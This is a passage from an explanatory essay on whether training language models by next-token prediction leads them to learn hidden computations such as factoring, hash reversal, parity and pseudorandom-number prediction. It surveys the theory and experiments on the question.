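A language model does a limited amount of work for each token, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one to factor the large products. The theorem also assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss. It is more encouraging for text whose continuations are easy both to check and to produce, because it shows that penalizing one token at a time can in principle enforce a property that only a whole passage has.

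Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on factoring. They consider texts that contain a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true. Checking such values is easy, but deciding whether any exist is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

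A next-token model for these texts could be used to solve SAT. For any formula φ, Lin and colleagues construct a related formula φ′ that always has at least one solution, but has a solution beginning with "true" if and only if φ has a solution. Given φ′, a model that always produced the right probabilities would assign "true" a probability above zero as the next symbol only when φ has a solution. It would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in the time it takes to predict one symbol. It would be enough for every probability to be right to within some constant factor.

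This limit holds however much data and computation go into training. Lin and colleagues allow the parameters to be anything at all, including the output of an impossibly powerful computer, provided that their number and the time per prediction grow only polynomially with the length of the text. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT even with the help of a polynomial amount of stored advice. (A network with exponentially many parameters could escape by storing all the answers in a table.)

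However, their result is about the worst case. It shows that any such model will be wrong about some formulas, but these could be rare enough to have almost no effect on the average log loss, and a typical textbook formula may be easy. The assumption about factoring concerns randomly chosen primes, so it supports a stronger conclusion about typical pages. Lin and colleagues note that most questions about how hard NP-complete problems are on average remain open.

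Their paper also shows that the difficulty comes from predicting in order. A model that only has to score a finished page can multiply the factors and compare the result with the product. A model with *latent variables*, which chooses some hidden symbols before it prints anything, could choose the primes first and then print their product, as the fast program does. It would generate perfect pages, but computing the probability of a given page, and therefore the model's log loss on it, requires summing over all the hidden choices that could have led to it, which can be intractable.

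### Half of a factor is enough

A predictor that can't factor the product can still predict some digits of the factors. Suppose a page gives the product *N* of two random 1,024-bit primes, followed by one of the primes, *p*, and then the other. In 1996 the cryptographer Don Coppersmith showed that anyone who has *N* and the leading half of *p* can compute the rest of *p* in polynomial time.

His method treats the missing half as the solution of an equation. It represents *p* as *a* + *x*, where *a* is the part already on the page, filled out with zeros, and *x* is the unknown remainder. Both *a* + *x* and *N* are multiples of *p*, so multiplying and adding them in different ways gives many polynomials in *x* whose values, at the correct *x*, are all multiples of some power *p*ᵐ. Lattice reduction then searches for a combination of these polynomials with very small coefficients. If *x* has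 at most about half as many digits as *p*, the value of this combination at the correct *x* is smaller in absolute value than *p*ᵐ. Since that value is also a multiple of *p*ᵐ, it must be zero. The correct *x* is therefore an ordinary root of a known polynomial, and standard numerical methods can find it.

A predictor that used Coppersmith's method would have a loss of about 512 bits on the leading half of *p*, or roughly the first 154 of its 309 decimal digits. It could then predict the rest of *p* with almost no loss and get the second prime by division. A predictor that could divide but didn't use Coppersmith's method would have a loss of about 1,024 bits. So an efficient algorithm can remove about half of the loss on a page of large factors, even if factoring is intractable.

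As with the hashed string, a predictor that can run the method 2ᵗ times can save about *t* more bits by guessing. A better prediction might also require a lot of mathematics. Lattice reduction is efficient in the cryptographer's sense, but it is a long calculation, and a network would have to complete it before predicting a digit.

### An experiment with five-digit primes

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained networks on multiplication and factoring. Each line of their data gave two different primes below 100,000, the smaller first, followed by their product. They padded each prime to five digits and the product to ten, and wrote the product in reverse order because multiplication by hand also starts with the last digit. They also spread the multiplication sign over three tokens and the arrow before the product over seven, to make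 the calculation easier to learn. They trained a network of the GPT2-Medium design, with about 400 million parameters, on 100 million random pairs.

One model trained on the lines as written, and another trained on the same lines with all the tokens in reverse order, so that the product came first. The 9,592 primes below 100,000 form about 46 million pairs, so the entropy of a line is ln(46 million), or 17.64 nats, in either direction. All of that entropy is in whichever comes first, the primes or the product.

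| Average loss in nats | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, primes first | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
| Trained model, primes first | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Best possible, product first | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Trained model, product first | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

(The paper's text gives the last total as 30.2 nats, but the separate losses add up to about 30.0.)

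The model that saw the primes before the product predicted the primes as well as possible but still multiplied imperfectly. Its loss on the product was 4.55 nats, about the same as guessing two of the ten digits at random and getting the other eight right. The model that saw the product first was much worse at finding the larger prime. The entropy of that prime without the product is 8.98 nats, and the model's loss was only 0.57 nats lower, a gain of less than one bit. Given the larger prime as well, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly.

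The model may have gained even the 0.57 nats without any factoring. A product close to ten billion must have two factors close to 100,000, while a smaller product allows a wider range. The size of the product alone therefore carries some information about the larger prime, which comes to 0.577 nats if one treats the primes as evenly spread. The model's gain is almost exactly the same, which suggests that it learned to use the size of the product and very little else.

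The model's loss on the product itself supports the same conclusion. A predictor that used only how large such products tend to be, and the fact that they almost always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, would have a loss of about 21.7 nats, and the model's was 21.56. If the model had also learned that the products are hardly ever divisible by 3, it could have reduced its loss by about another 0.4 nats.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two directions to the difficulty of factoring. They expect larger models to master multiplication long before they can extract much about the larger prime. That is very plausible for numbers with hundreds of digits, but the numbers in the experiment have at most ten. A computer can factor these by trial division, dividing by each prime below 100,000 until one divides evenly. This takes at most 9,592 divisions, a fraction of a second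 on a laptop, so no cryptographic assumption implies that a network should fail at this size.

The model might also have been able to memorize a table of answers. If the 100 million pairs were drawn independently, they would have included nearly 90% of all possible pairs. Recording the larger prime for every product would take roughly 600 million bits, or only about 1.5 bits per model parameter. The model evidently learned neither the table nor the method. The experiment doesn't establish whether other values of the same parameters would have worked, or whether the calculation is too long for a network of this depth. In either case, the failure is specific to this network and training run, and factoring numbers of this size is easy.

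### Running rule 30 backwards

Finzi and colleagues report a similar result for a function with a reputation for being hard to reverse. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change together according to a fixed rule. The new value of a cell is

left XOR (centre OR right),

where "left", "centre" and "right" stand for the old values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one is. Finzi and colleagues joined the ends of the row to make a ring, ran the rule for eight steps, and trained transformers to predict the starting row and the final row in both orders. With the starting row first, the model's loss came down to the entropy. With the final row first, the loss stayed above it at the different ring sizes they tried.

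They describe rule 30 as a conjectured one-way function, although they note that it is unlike the ones cryptographers use. But eight steps of it on a ring are cheap to reverse if one can see the whole final row. *Cellular Automata in Cryptographic Random Generators* explains why. Because the left neighbour enters the rule through XOR, one can rearrange the rule to get

old left = new centre XOR (old centre OR old right).

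Given a guess for two adjacent cells of the earlier row, this formula gives the cell to their left, then the next one, and so on around the ring until the values either match the guess or contradict it. Two cells have only four possible combinations of values, so a row has at most four possible predecessors. Going back eight steps involves at most 4⁸, or 65,536, chains of rows, whatever the size of the ring.

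The search is usually far smaller. The same paper proves that a row containing the pattern 010 has only one possible predecessor. Only about one in 4,000 random rings of 64 cells lacks that pattern, so one can usually reverse the eight steps without guessing, by going around the ring eight times.

Rule 30's reputation comes partly from a different problem. Stephen Wolfram proposed using the successive values of a single cell as a stream of random bits, and an attacker who sees only that cell has much less information. Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach still broke the scheme. For a ring of 300 cells, their method has a 50% chance of recovering the starting row after about 2¹⁸ guesses (fewer than 300,000).

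So the gap Finzi and colleagues measured is a real difference in what their networks learned, but it isn't evidence that networks run into cryptographic hardness. The reverse calculation is short for a computer, but it consists of many small steps that each depend on the one before, which may have made it difficult for a transformer.

### Reading ordinary text backwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues made the same comparison on ordinary web text. In theory, the direction of prediction shouldn't matter, because a passage has the same total entropy either way. Claude Shannon pointed this out in 1951, when he asked people to guess the letters of English text forwards and backwards. Guessing backwards felt much harder, but their scores were only slightly worse.

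The networks also did slightly worse at predicting text backwards. For English, GPT2-Medium reached a loss of 2.88 nats per token when trained to predict the next token and 2.902, or 0.76% more, when trained to predict the previous one. For French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65%. The forward model also had the lower loss in the six other languages that Papadopoulos and colleagues first tested. The gap generally grew with the size of the model and the length of its context. At the smallest size, about 5 million parameters, the English model was a little better backwards. Rebuilding the list of tokens from reversed text made no real difference, so the gap wasn't caused by how the text had been split into tokens.

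Since the entropy is the same in both directions, the backward model's additional loss must be error that a better predictor could remove. Over a passage of 256 tokens, it comes to about 6 nats in English and 19 in French. This is a lower limit on the backward model's total error, because any avoidable loss that the two models share, such as loss from a computation that is equally hard in both directions, cancels out in the comparison.

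A gap can appear even in text that contains no one-way computation, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much one-way computation ordinary text contains. Papadopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial texts in which one string of bits determines another through a linear map, where each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits. Such a map is easy to reverse with ordinary algebra. But if each output bit depends on only a few input bits, each input bit usually depends on many output bits, and maps with many dependencies were harder for the networks to learn.

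In one test, they trained models in both directions until each had learned a map perfectly, then changed a few entries of the forward map and trained them for 400 more steps. After six changes, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. After two changes, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference within the margin of error. They suggest that human languages may have developed in a similar way, because forms are easier to teach when they require only small changes to what a listener hearing words in order already expects. They leave open whether the gap in real text comes from patterns that a backward model cannot represent or from patterns that it can represent but learns more slowly.

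## What decides whether training moves towards the hidden computation?

Training can fail to find a fast method for predicting a text, even when one exists and the network is large enough to carry it out. This may be why Papadopoulos and colleagues' network failed to factor small products.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small adjustments to the network, each based on a batch of examples. It doesn't compare whole programs and pick the best one, so a useful computation has to develop through small changes that each help a little. Whether it does depends on how much a half-finished version improves predictions, how much the finished version would reduce total error over the training set, and whether the network can get most of that reduction in an easier way.

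### Parity and partial credit

Hash functions typically scramble their input in many rounds. Suppose a short calculation can undo all the rounds of some weak hash, and a network has learned to undo half of them. The network then has an intermediate value that looks about as random as the hash. Its guesses about the input are no better than before, so its loss is the same as if it had learned nothing.

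The simplest function that behaves like this is parity, which is whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a random bit string is odd or even. If those positions are the second, fifth and ninth, a predictor that uses only the second and fifth bits is right exactly half the time, because the ninth bit reverses the answer in half of all strings. Its loss is 1 bit per answer, the same as if it ignored the whole string. Once it also uses the ninth bit, its loss is zero.

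If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of the positions in a set *S* is the product of those bits, χ_S(*x*). For uniformly random *x*,

E[χ_S(*x*) χ_S′(*x*)] = 1 if *S*′ = *S*, and 0 otherwise.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a learner guesses a set of positions, its accuracy doesn't show whether any of them are right unless all of them are.

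Gaussian elimination, however, can learn parity easily. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions count, and slightly more examples than there are bits are enough to solve the equations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats parity as the standard example of a problem that is easy for an algorithm that can examine individual examples and very hard for one that receives only averages over many examples. A single average can be noticeably correlated with only a few of the 2ᵈ possible parities of *d* bits. If the true parity is not one of those few, the average is nearly the same whichever of the other parities is true.

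Gradient descent works with averages, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how little these contain. Suppose someone picks one of the 2ᵈ parities at random. For any setting *w* of the network's parameters, the variance of the average gradient across the possible choices is at most

*G*(*w*)² / 2ᵈ,

where *G*(*w*) bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 30 bits, that is about a billionth of *G*(*w*)². The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't escape it. In their experiment, the network had ten hidden units for each input bit, more than enough to represent any parity. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits it made no progress beyond guessing.

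This doesn't quite prove that training must fail, because developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a few examples, and these gradients contain more information than the average gradient does. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), note that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. They and others later showed that SGD itself can learn parities with a highly artificial network designed for the purpose. Barzilai and Shamir, in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), conclude that the explanation in terms of averages is incomplete.

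They instead proved that unmodified SGD cannot train ordinary two-layer networks to learn periodic functions, which extend parity to continuous inputs, if the number of examples is polynomial in the number of inputs. In their analysis, the gradient's random variation between examples is much larger than its average, so the first-layer weights move almost like a random walk. With many inputs, a random walk ends up nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, so the network never comes to depend on the combination of inputs that determines the answer.

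### How networks learn small parities

But training can find a parity that involves only a few of the bits. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits. For every configuration, at least one of the four learning rates they tried led to the exact answer within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Transformers also succeeded, although they needed larger batches. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string's length, with an exponent that increased with the number of relevant bits.

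In most of these runs the network did no better than chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that training was not a random search for the right positions, though it looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Runs that began with the same parameters also took similar amounts of time, even when they were trained on different examples.

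Training can find the relevant positions without testing one set after another because an untrained network's neurons compute crude functions, such as whether most of their inputs are 1, that are very slightly correlated with small parities. In the simplest case that Barak and colleagues analyse, a single neuron starts with the same weight on every bit. If there are 101 bits and the answer is the parity of two of them, their formula gives an average gradient of magnitude about 0.040 on each of the two relevant weights, compared with 0.0004 on each of the other 99. The relevant weights therefore move faster from the first step, long before the network's answers improve.

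The partial credit shrinks so fast with the number of interacting bits that it soon becomes useless. Detecting a correlation of 0.040 against random variation takes on the order of 1/0.040², or about 600, examples. If the answer depends on four of the 101 bits, the gradient on the relevant weights falls to about 0.0004, and the number of examples rises to around 6 million. With six relevant bits, it rises to around 6 billion.

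A flat loss curve is thus weak evidence that a network is learning nothing. For one idealised architecture, Barak and colleagues proved that nearly all the training time passes while the error rate is still at least 49%. The length of the plateau also depends on the training method. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports long plateaus for ordinary gradient descent on parities of two bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50, and proposes a modified update rule that shortens them. Network size can matter too. In the idealised setting of *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a network that starts below a critical effective width may receive gradients of exactly zero whatever the target function is, so it can't progress towards it.

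Targets for intermediate steps can provide a learning signal that the final answer alone does not. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of images, each containing one straight line, to predict the parity of the lines' slopes (up or down). A network given only the final answer learned much more slowly than one also given the slope of each line. With enough images in a set, it made no visible progress in 20,000 training steps, while the other network was trained for only 2,500. Similarly, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity reduces it to a two-bit parity, which takes far fewer examples to learn. Text that includes the author's working can help in the same way, but a page with only a hash and its input contains no intermediate steps.

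### Four millionths of a bit per token

Suppose a training set of 10¹³ tokens contains a million lines that each print a weak hash of a random 40-bit number, followed by the number, and that a short calculation reverses this hash. A network that learned the calculation would reduce its loss by 40 bits per line, or 40 million bits in total, which averages to four millionths of a bit per token over the training set. A slightly better guess about a common word, which reduced the loss by a thousandth of a bit on one token in twenty, would lower the average loss by about twelve times as much.

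The total saving is not trivial, however. Finzi and colleagues count the length of a program against the bits it saves, and by that standard the best model of this training set would include the calculation even if it took several million bits to write down. Gradient descent instead updates the model to lower the loss on the current batch, without weighing program length against total savings.

One of these lines appears every ten million tokens, so an update that averages over ten million tokens will include about one. The network's loss on that line is high, so the line has a strong effect for its length, but mostly it makes its own digits more likely. The next line contains different digits, so these effects cancel over many lines and leave a weak common signal in favour of the calculation. A million lines may be too few for that signal to emerge. In the example with 101 bits, a million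 lines would be plenty for a parity of two bits but too few for a parity of four.

Even a model whose average loss is close to the minimum may have missed a great deal. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved this for structure that spans long distances. Let *I* be the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence, which is the number of bits by which knowing the whole past would reduce the loss on the whole future. The best predictor that looks only at the last ℓ symbols has an average excess loss of at most

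*I* / ℓ

compared with one that remembers everything. A predictor with a short memory does badly on a symbol only when that symbol depends on something it has forgotten. But then the symbol itself reveals some of what was forgotten, and it is now within the predictor's memory. The total cost of these surprises can't exceed *I*.

For instance, if a machine endlessly repeats a random sequence of a million bits, a predictor can nearly always work out the machine's position in the sequence from the last few dozen bits. It doesn't need to store anything from the previous repetition.

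If a predictor retains none of the clues in a detective novel and assigns equal probability to eight suspects, it has a loss of 3 bits when the detective reveals the murderer's name. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 bits per token. This predictor would be hard to distinguish by average loss alone from one that had identified the murderer.

Sharan and colleagues interpret their theorem partly as an argument against training and evaluating models by average loss, at least where long-range structure matters. They suggest scoring a model only at selected points, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to uncommon words. The theorem means that a model can have a low average loss without having learned such structure, and the same goes for a rare hidden computation. It doesn't show that large networks fail to learn the structure. A real network learns far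 more from its context than a table of short phrases does, and predictors that rely on such tables need a number of examples that grows exponentially with ℓ.

### Memorised answers and calibrated guesses

Many web pages print the hash of the word "password" under MD5, an older hash function with a 128-bit output. The hash begins 5f4dcc3b. A network can predict "password" when it follows this hash by memorising the pair, without computing or reversing MD5. Each new appearance of the pair strengthens the same association, so training steadily reinforces memorisation, but it does not do the same for a partly learned method of reversing the hash.

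A model with billions of parameters has ample room to memorise which of a million common passwords goes with each hash. If it already knows the passwords, this takes about 20 bits per hash, or 20 million bits in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 for very small transformers that memorised random labels. Depending on the estimate, the 20 million bits would fill between 6 and 26 million parameters.

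Besides room to store a pair, a network needs to see it often enough to memorise it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model with a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Storing a pair that appears only once doesn't help the network, because the pair doesn't come up again.

The number of pairs seen once still predicts how often a new one will appear. This follows from an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next item in a random sample will be new is close to the fraction of the sample that appeared exactly once. If a training set has a million lines of password hashes, and 300,000 of them contain a pair found nowhere else, then about 30% of further lines from the same source will contain an unfamiliar pair. Memorisation can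 remove most of the loss on the other 70%, so a method of reversing the hashes could improve only the predictions on the 30%.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used Turing's estimator to explain why language models state falsehoods. They consider facts that follow no rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model makes up such facts at a rate at least about equal to the fraction of them that appear exactly once in its training data, less some terms that are usually small. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also describe a simple learner that comes close to this limit. It memorises every answer it has seen, and for the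 other questions it spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.

The bound has exceptions. *Innovation* (2026) observes that one version of it guarantees nothing when the training set is too large relative to the number of plausible statements that never appear in it. A miscalibrated model can also fall below the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an experiment that shifted a model's probability towards facts it had learned well, which made it state fewer falsehoods. This may be worthwhile in a product, but the log loss used in pretraining penalizes miscalibration.

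Kalai and Vempala also exclude facts that a rule determines, such as 572 < 120,523, because a model could learn the rule. This would seem to exclude hash pairs, since the hash function determines them all, even though a hash pair is as arbitrary as a stranger's birthday to a predictor that can't reverse the function. Training such a predictor will produce something close to the learner that memorises some answers and guesses evenly at the rest.

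Training can move a model towards the even guess without memorising anything. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured this for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the rest of a model stays fixed. Each training example was a random string, and a predictor that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 704 bits on it. The original model, a small one from the Qwen family, had a loss of 1,068 bits on such strings because its predictions were suited to ordinary text. After 16,000 steps on the largest set, an adapter had reduced that to about 840 bits, even on strings it had never seen. It had learned to treat the tokens as more or less random, but its loss was not below 704 bits on any training string, so by the paper's measure it had memorised nothing. Adapters trained on fewer strings did memorise many of them.

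A model that memorises answers may still learn the underlying computation later. When Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a small, fixed set of parity examples, the networks first memorised the answers, and some learned to compute the parity much later. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised ordinary text until their capacity was full and then relied more on general patterns. Large models reach this point early in training. A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as a recent model of that size did, it can store only 0.002 bits per token, so it has to find patterns in most text. A list of password hashes would still take up less than a thousandth of its capacity, so the capacity limit does little to make it learn how to reverse them.

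### The dispute over the minimum of the loss

Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether the difficulty of the prediction task affects what a trained model will do. One commenter objected that one can infer very little about the trained system from what the loss function "would like". Another imagined rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained player wins a third of the time, it has learned nothing about codes, and calling its task hard isn't very informative.

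A defender of the post conceded that we can learn little from the minimum of the loss. He took Yudkowsky's argument to be about the direction of training, which continues to favour improvement beyond the human level because a system with roughly human abilities can still lower its loss on these texts by getting better at inference.

Yudkowsky's argument does rebut the claim he originally targeted, that a system trained on human text can't surpass the people who wrote it. A network that could reverse hashes would also have a lower loss than one that couldn't. But gradient descent works through small changes, and small changes towards reversing hashes may not lower the loss. With a parity of many bits, such changes have almost no effect on the loss until the solution is nearly complete. With a sound hash, no efficient training procedure can succeed. The critics are therefore right that Yudkowsky's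 most vivid examples are poor examples of what training moves a network towards.

A second exchange was about a more modest strategy, in which a network that has to predict a hash before seeing the sentence guesses the sentence, hashes its guess, and gives that hash some extra probability. One commenter thought this must have some benefit, however unlikely the guess was. Another replied that training would eliminate a strategy that succeeded so rarely, and that giving each character its base rate would do better.

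Whether training moves towards the hidden computation depends on how much probability the network gives its guess. Suppose the guess is right on one page in a million. If the network puts half its probability on the guessed hash and spreads the rest evenly over all possible hashes, it loses an extra bit on almost every page. It saves 255 bits on the rare page where the guess is right, an average of only 0.0003 bits per page. If it instead gives the guess a probability of one in a million, it loses almost nothing on ordinary pages and saves 236 bits on the rare page. So log loss favours the strategy in principle, as long as the probability given to the guess roughly matches how often it is right. In practice, the total saving over a million such pages is about 236 bits, while even a very compact program for SHA-256 takes a few thousand bits. The second commenter was therefore right about what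 training would do, at least when the sentence is hard to guess.

Both objections are weaker for the mouse trial and the jury's verdict. A network that learns that drugs of a certain type seldom shrink tumours lowers its loss by a fraction of a bit on many papers, and learning which doses are usually too low reduces it a little more. Each piece of knowledge helps without the others. Trial reports are also far more common than lines of hashes, and the network can't memorise a result before it first appears. A model that already predicted results as well as the best pharmacologist could still lower its loss by learning something the pharmacologist had missed, if the method section contained a usable clue.

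## In which experiments did networks learn a computation the text did not show?

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to predict some sequences that look random, even when the training text contains only the sequences and nothing about the program that produced them. Researchers have studied this most closely with the linear congruential generator, a simple way for a computer to produce random-looking numbers. It computes each number *x′* from the previous number *x* by the rule

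*x′* = (*ax* + *c*) mod *m*,

where "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*. Take *a* = 5, *c* = 3, *m* = 16 and a starting value of 1. The next number is 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. After that comes 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 11. The full sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

and then it starts again at 1.

Anyone who knows that *m* is 16 can work out the rest of the sequence from the first three numbers. The sequence goes up by 7 and then by 3, and each change is *a* times the one before, mod 16. The only multiplier that turns 7 into 3 is 5 (5 × 7 = 35, which is 3 mod 16). Given *a*, the first two numbers determine *c*. After the third number, the conditional entropy of the sequence is zero, so any further loss comes from failing to do the calculation.

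### Predicting an unfamiliar generator

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained small transformers on sequences from many such generators and tested them on values of *a* and *c* that never appeared in training. To pass this test, a network has to infer the generator's behaviour from the numbers it has seen so far, rather than memorise sequences. With *m* fixed at 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head (the component that retrieves information from earlier tokens) was enough. When *m* was 2³² (about 4.3 billion), a two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy once it had seen enough of the sequence.

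The networks didn't use the algebra above. They used a weakness of these generators that shows up when one writes the numbers in binary:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eight numbers | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 |
| Next eight numbers | 1001 | 0000 | 0011 | 0010 | 1101 | 0100 | 0111 | 0110 |

The last digit alternates between 1 and 0, the last two digits repeat every four numbers, and the last three repeat every eight. A predictor that looks back eight numbers can therefore copy the last three of the four digits.

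Tao and colleagues found good evidence that their one-layer network worked this way. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th positions, and so on. To predict a number, its attention head relied most on the number 2ᵏ places back, where 2ᵏ was the largest power of two that fit within the sequence so far. When they blocked every link except this strongest one, the network still copied the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones, so it evidently needed the weaker links for those. The network received each number as a single arbitrary token, so it had to learn the binary digits on its own.

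This method needs much more text than the algebra does. For the power-of-two moduli and full-length cycles in these tests, three numbers determine the rest, however large *m* is. The number of examples the networks needed grew roughly as the fourth root of *m*, doubling when *m* was multiplied by 16. Between the third number and that point, the networks incurred a loss on numbers that the earlier text already determined.

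Networks needed at least three layers to predict sequences whose modulus was also unfamiliar. A six-layer network trained on 32,768 different moduli could predict sequences with new moduli up to 2¹⁶, although the accuracy threshold in this test was only 60%. In a four-layer network, Tao and colleagues found an attention head that picked out the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of *m*. To test this, they inserted the head's output from a sequence with modulus 1,024 while the network was reading one with modulus 2,048. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Other heads grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by particular primes or products of primes, and disabling one of these heads mainly caused errors in the digits that depended on its primes.

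The network learned the method late in training. It first learned to copy sequences that repeated within its context, which requires no arithmetic. Much later, it abruptly became able to predict sequences too long to repeat within its context, and its accuracy on unfamiliar generators rose at the same time. Training only on the long sequences also worked, so the copying stage wasn't necessary.

Success on the training data alone is much weaker evidence that a network learned the computation. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that a one-layer transformer can carry out the linear congruential rule. They also report near-perfect accuracy for networks trained on output from the Mersenne Twister, a more complicated generator, but they measured it on the training sequences, which a network of that size could have memorised.

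### Generators that hide their state

Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they never print the number the recurrence produces. One version keeps a hidden 16-bit number, or state, and updates it by the same rule as before. It then XORs the top and bottom halves of the state, rotates the resulting eight bits by an amount that depends on the state's top three bits, and prints the result. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, generates random numbers with a 128-bit version by default.

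In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers to predict these generators with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²², and again tested them on new values of *a* and *c*. To exceed 90% accuracy, the networks needed about ½√*m* outputs, or 128 for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state. By Tao and Barkeshli's count of the unknown bits, five or six outputs could in principle identify *a*, *c* and the state at either size. Almost all the loss after the first five or six outputs is therefore due to the network's limitations, since the text already contains the information needed to predict the rest.

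A network can learn to predict a generator's output even when the text shows only a very small part of the generator's state. In one test, the generator printed only the top bit of a 16-bit state, with no scrambling. By the 256th bit, the network predicted the next bit with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Networks needed help with training to learn large moduli. With a modulus of 2²⁰, a network that started from random parameters had only 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps (guessing would give 0.1%). Tao and Barkeshli then started from a network already trained on 2¹⁸. They initially drew 1% of the training sequences from the smaller modulus and reduced that share to zero over the first 50,000 steps. This network reached 97% accuracy. For 2²², they started from the 2²⁰ network and reached 93%. The comparison used a fixed training budget, so a longer run from random parameters might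 also have succeeded.

Tao and Barkeshli can only partly explain how these networks work. The network for the 16-bit generator grouped its internal representations of tokens by how many zeros each token has in binary and how many separate runs those zeros form. Rotating the bits changes neither property if the bits are treated as a circle. The same groups appeared at larger moduli, which probably explains why starting from a smaller problem helped so much. Accuracy again jumped at powers of two, but Tao and Barkeshli leave working out the full method to future work.

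They say their results go beyond published attacks because the network isn't told *a* or the scrambling rule. But on practical generators, the network would need far more outputs than the attacks do. If the ½√*m* rule held for NumPy's 128-bit generator, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs. A 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues needs 64 outputs and up to 20,000 hours of processor time, if the attacker knows the multiplier and the scrambling rule.

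These results are consistent with the theory of pseudorandom generators, because the designers of congruential generators don't claim that these generators meet the theory's definition. The experiments show that training can find a weakness in a generator that has one, but they provide no evidence about generators without weaknesses.

### Text with missing inputs

The author of a text often starts from facts that the text omits. Finzi and colleagues built two experiments in which this is the case, and compare them to an example from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever about a murder mystery whose last pages name the criminal. A reader has to work out the name from the evidence, but the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then invented evidence to match.

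In one experiment, a program picked a random row of 32 bits and ran the cellular automaton rule 30 on it for four steps. The text gave the starting row with the first *h* bits removed, followed by the complete final row, which the network had to predict. Because the missing bits are random, no predictor can have an average loss below *h* bits if different missing bits always produce different final rows. With five bits missing, however, up to 13 cells of the final row depend on them, and a predictor that assigns even odds to each of those 13 cells has a loss of 13 bits instead of 5.

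To reach the minimum, a predictor can try every possible value of the missing bits, run rule 30 on each, and discard the candidates that disagree with each cell of the final row as it appears. The networks reached the minimum for every *h* from 0 to 5. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with *h*, as expected if the networks were testing all 2ʰ candidates, although Finzi and colleagues didn't confirm this by examining the networks. With *h* = 5, there are only 32 candidates, but each further missing bit would double the computation, as in the search for a hashed string.

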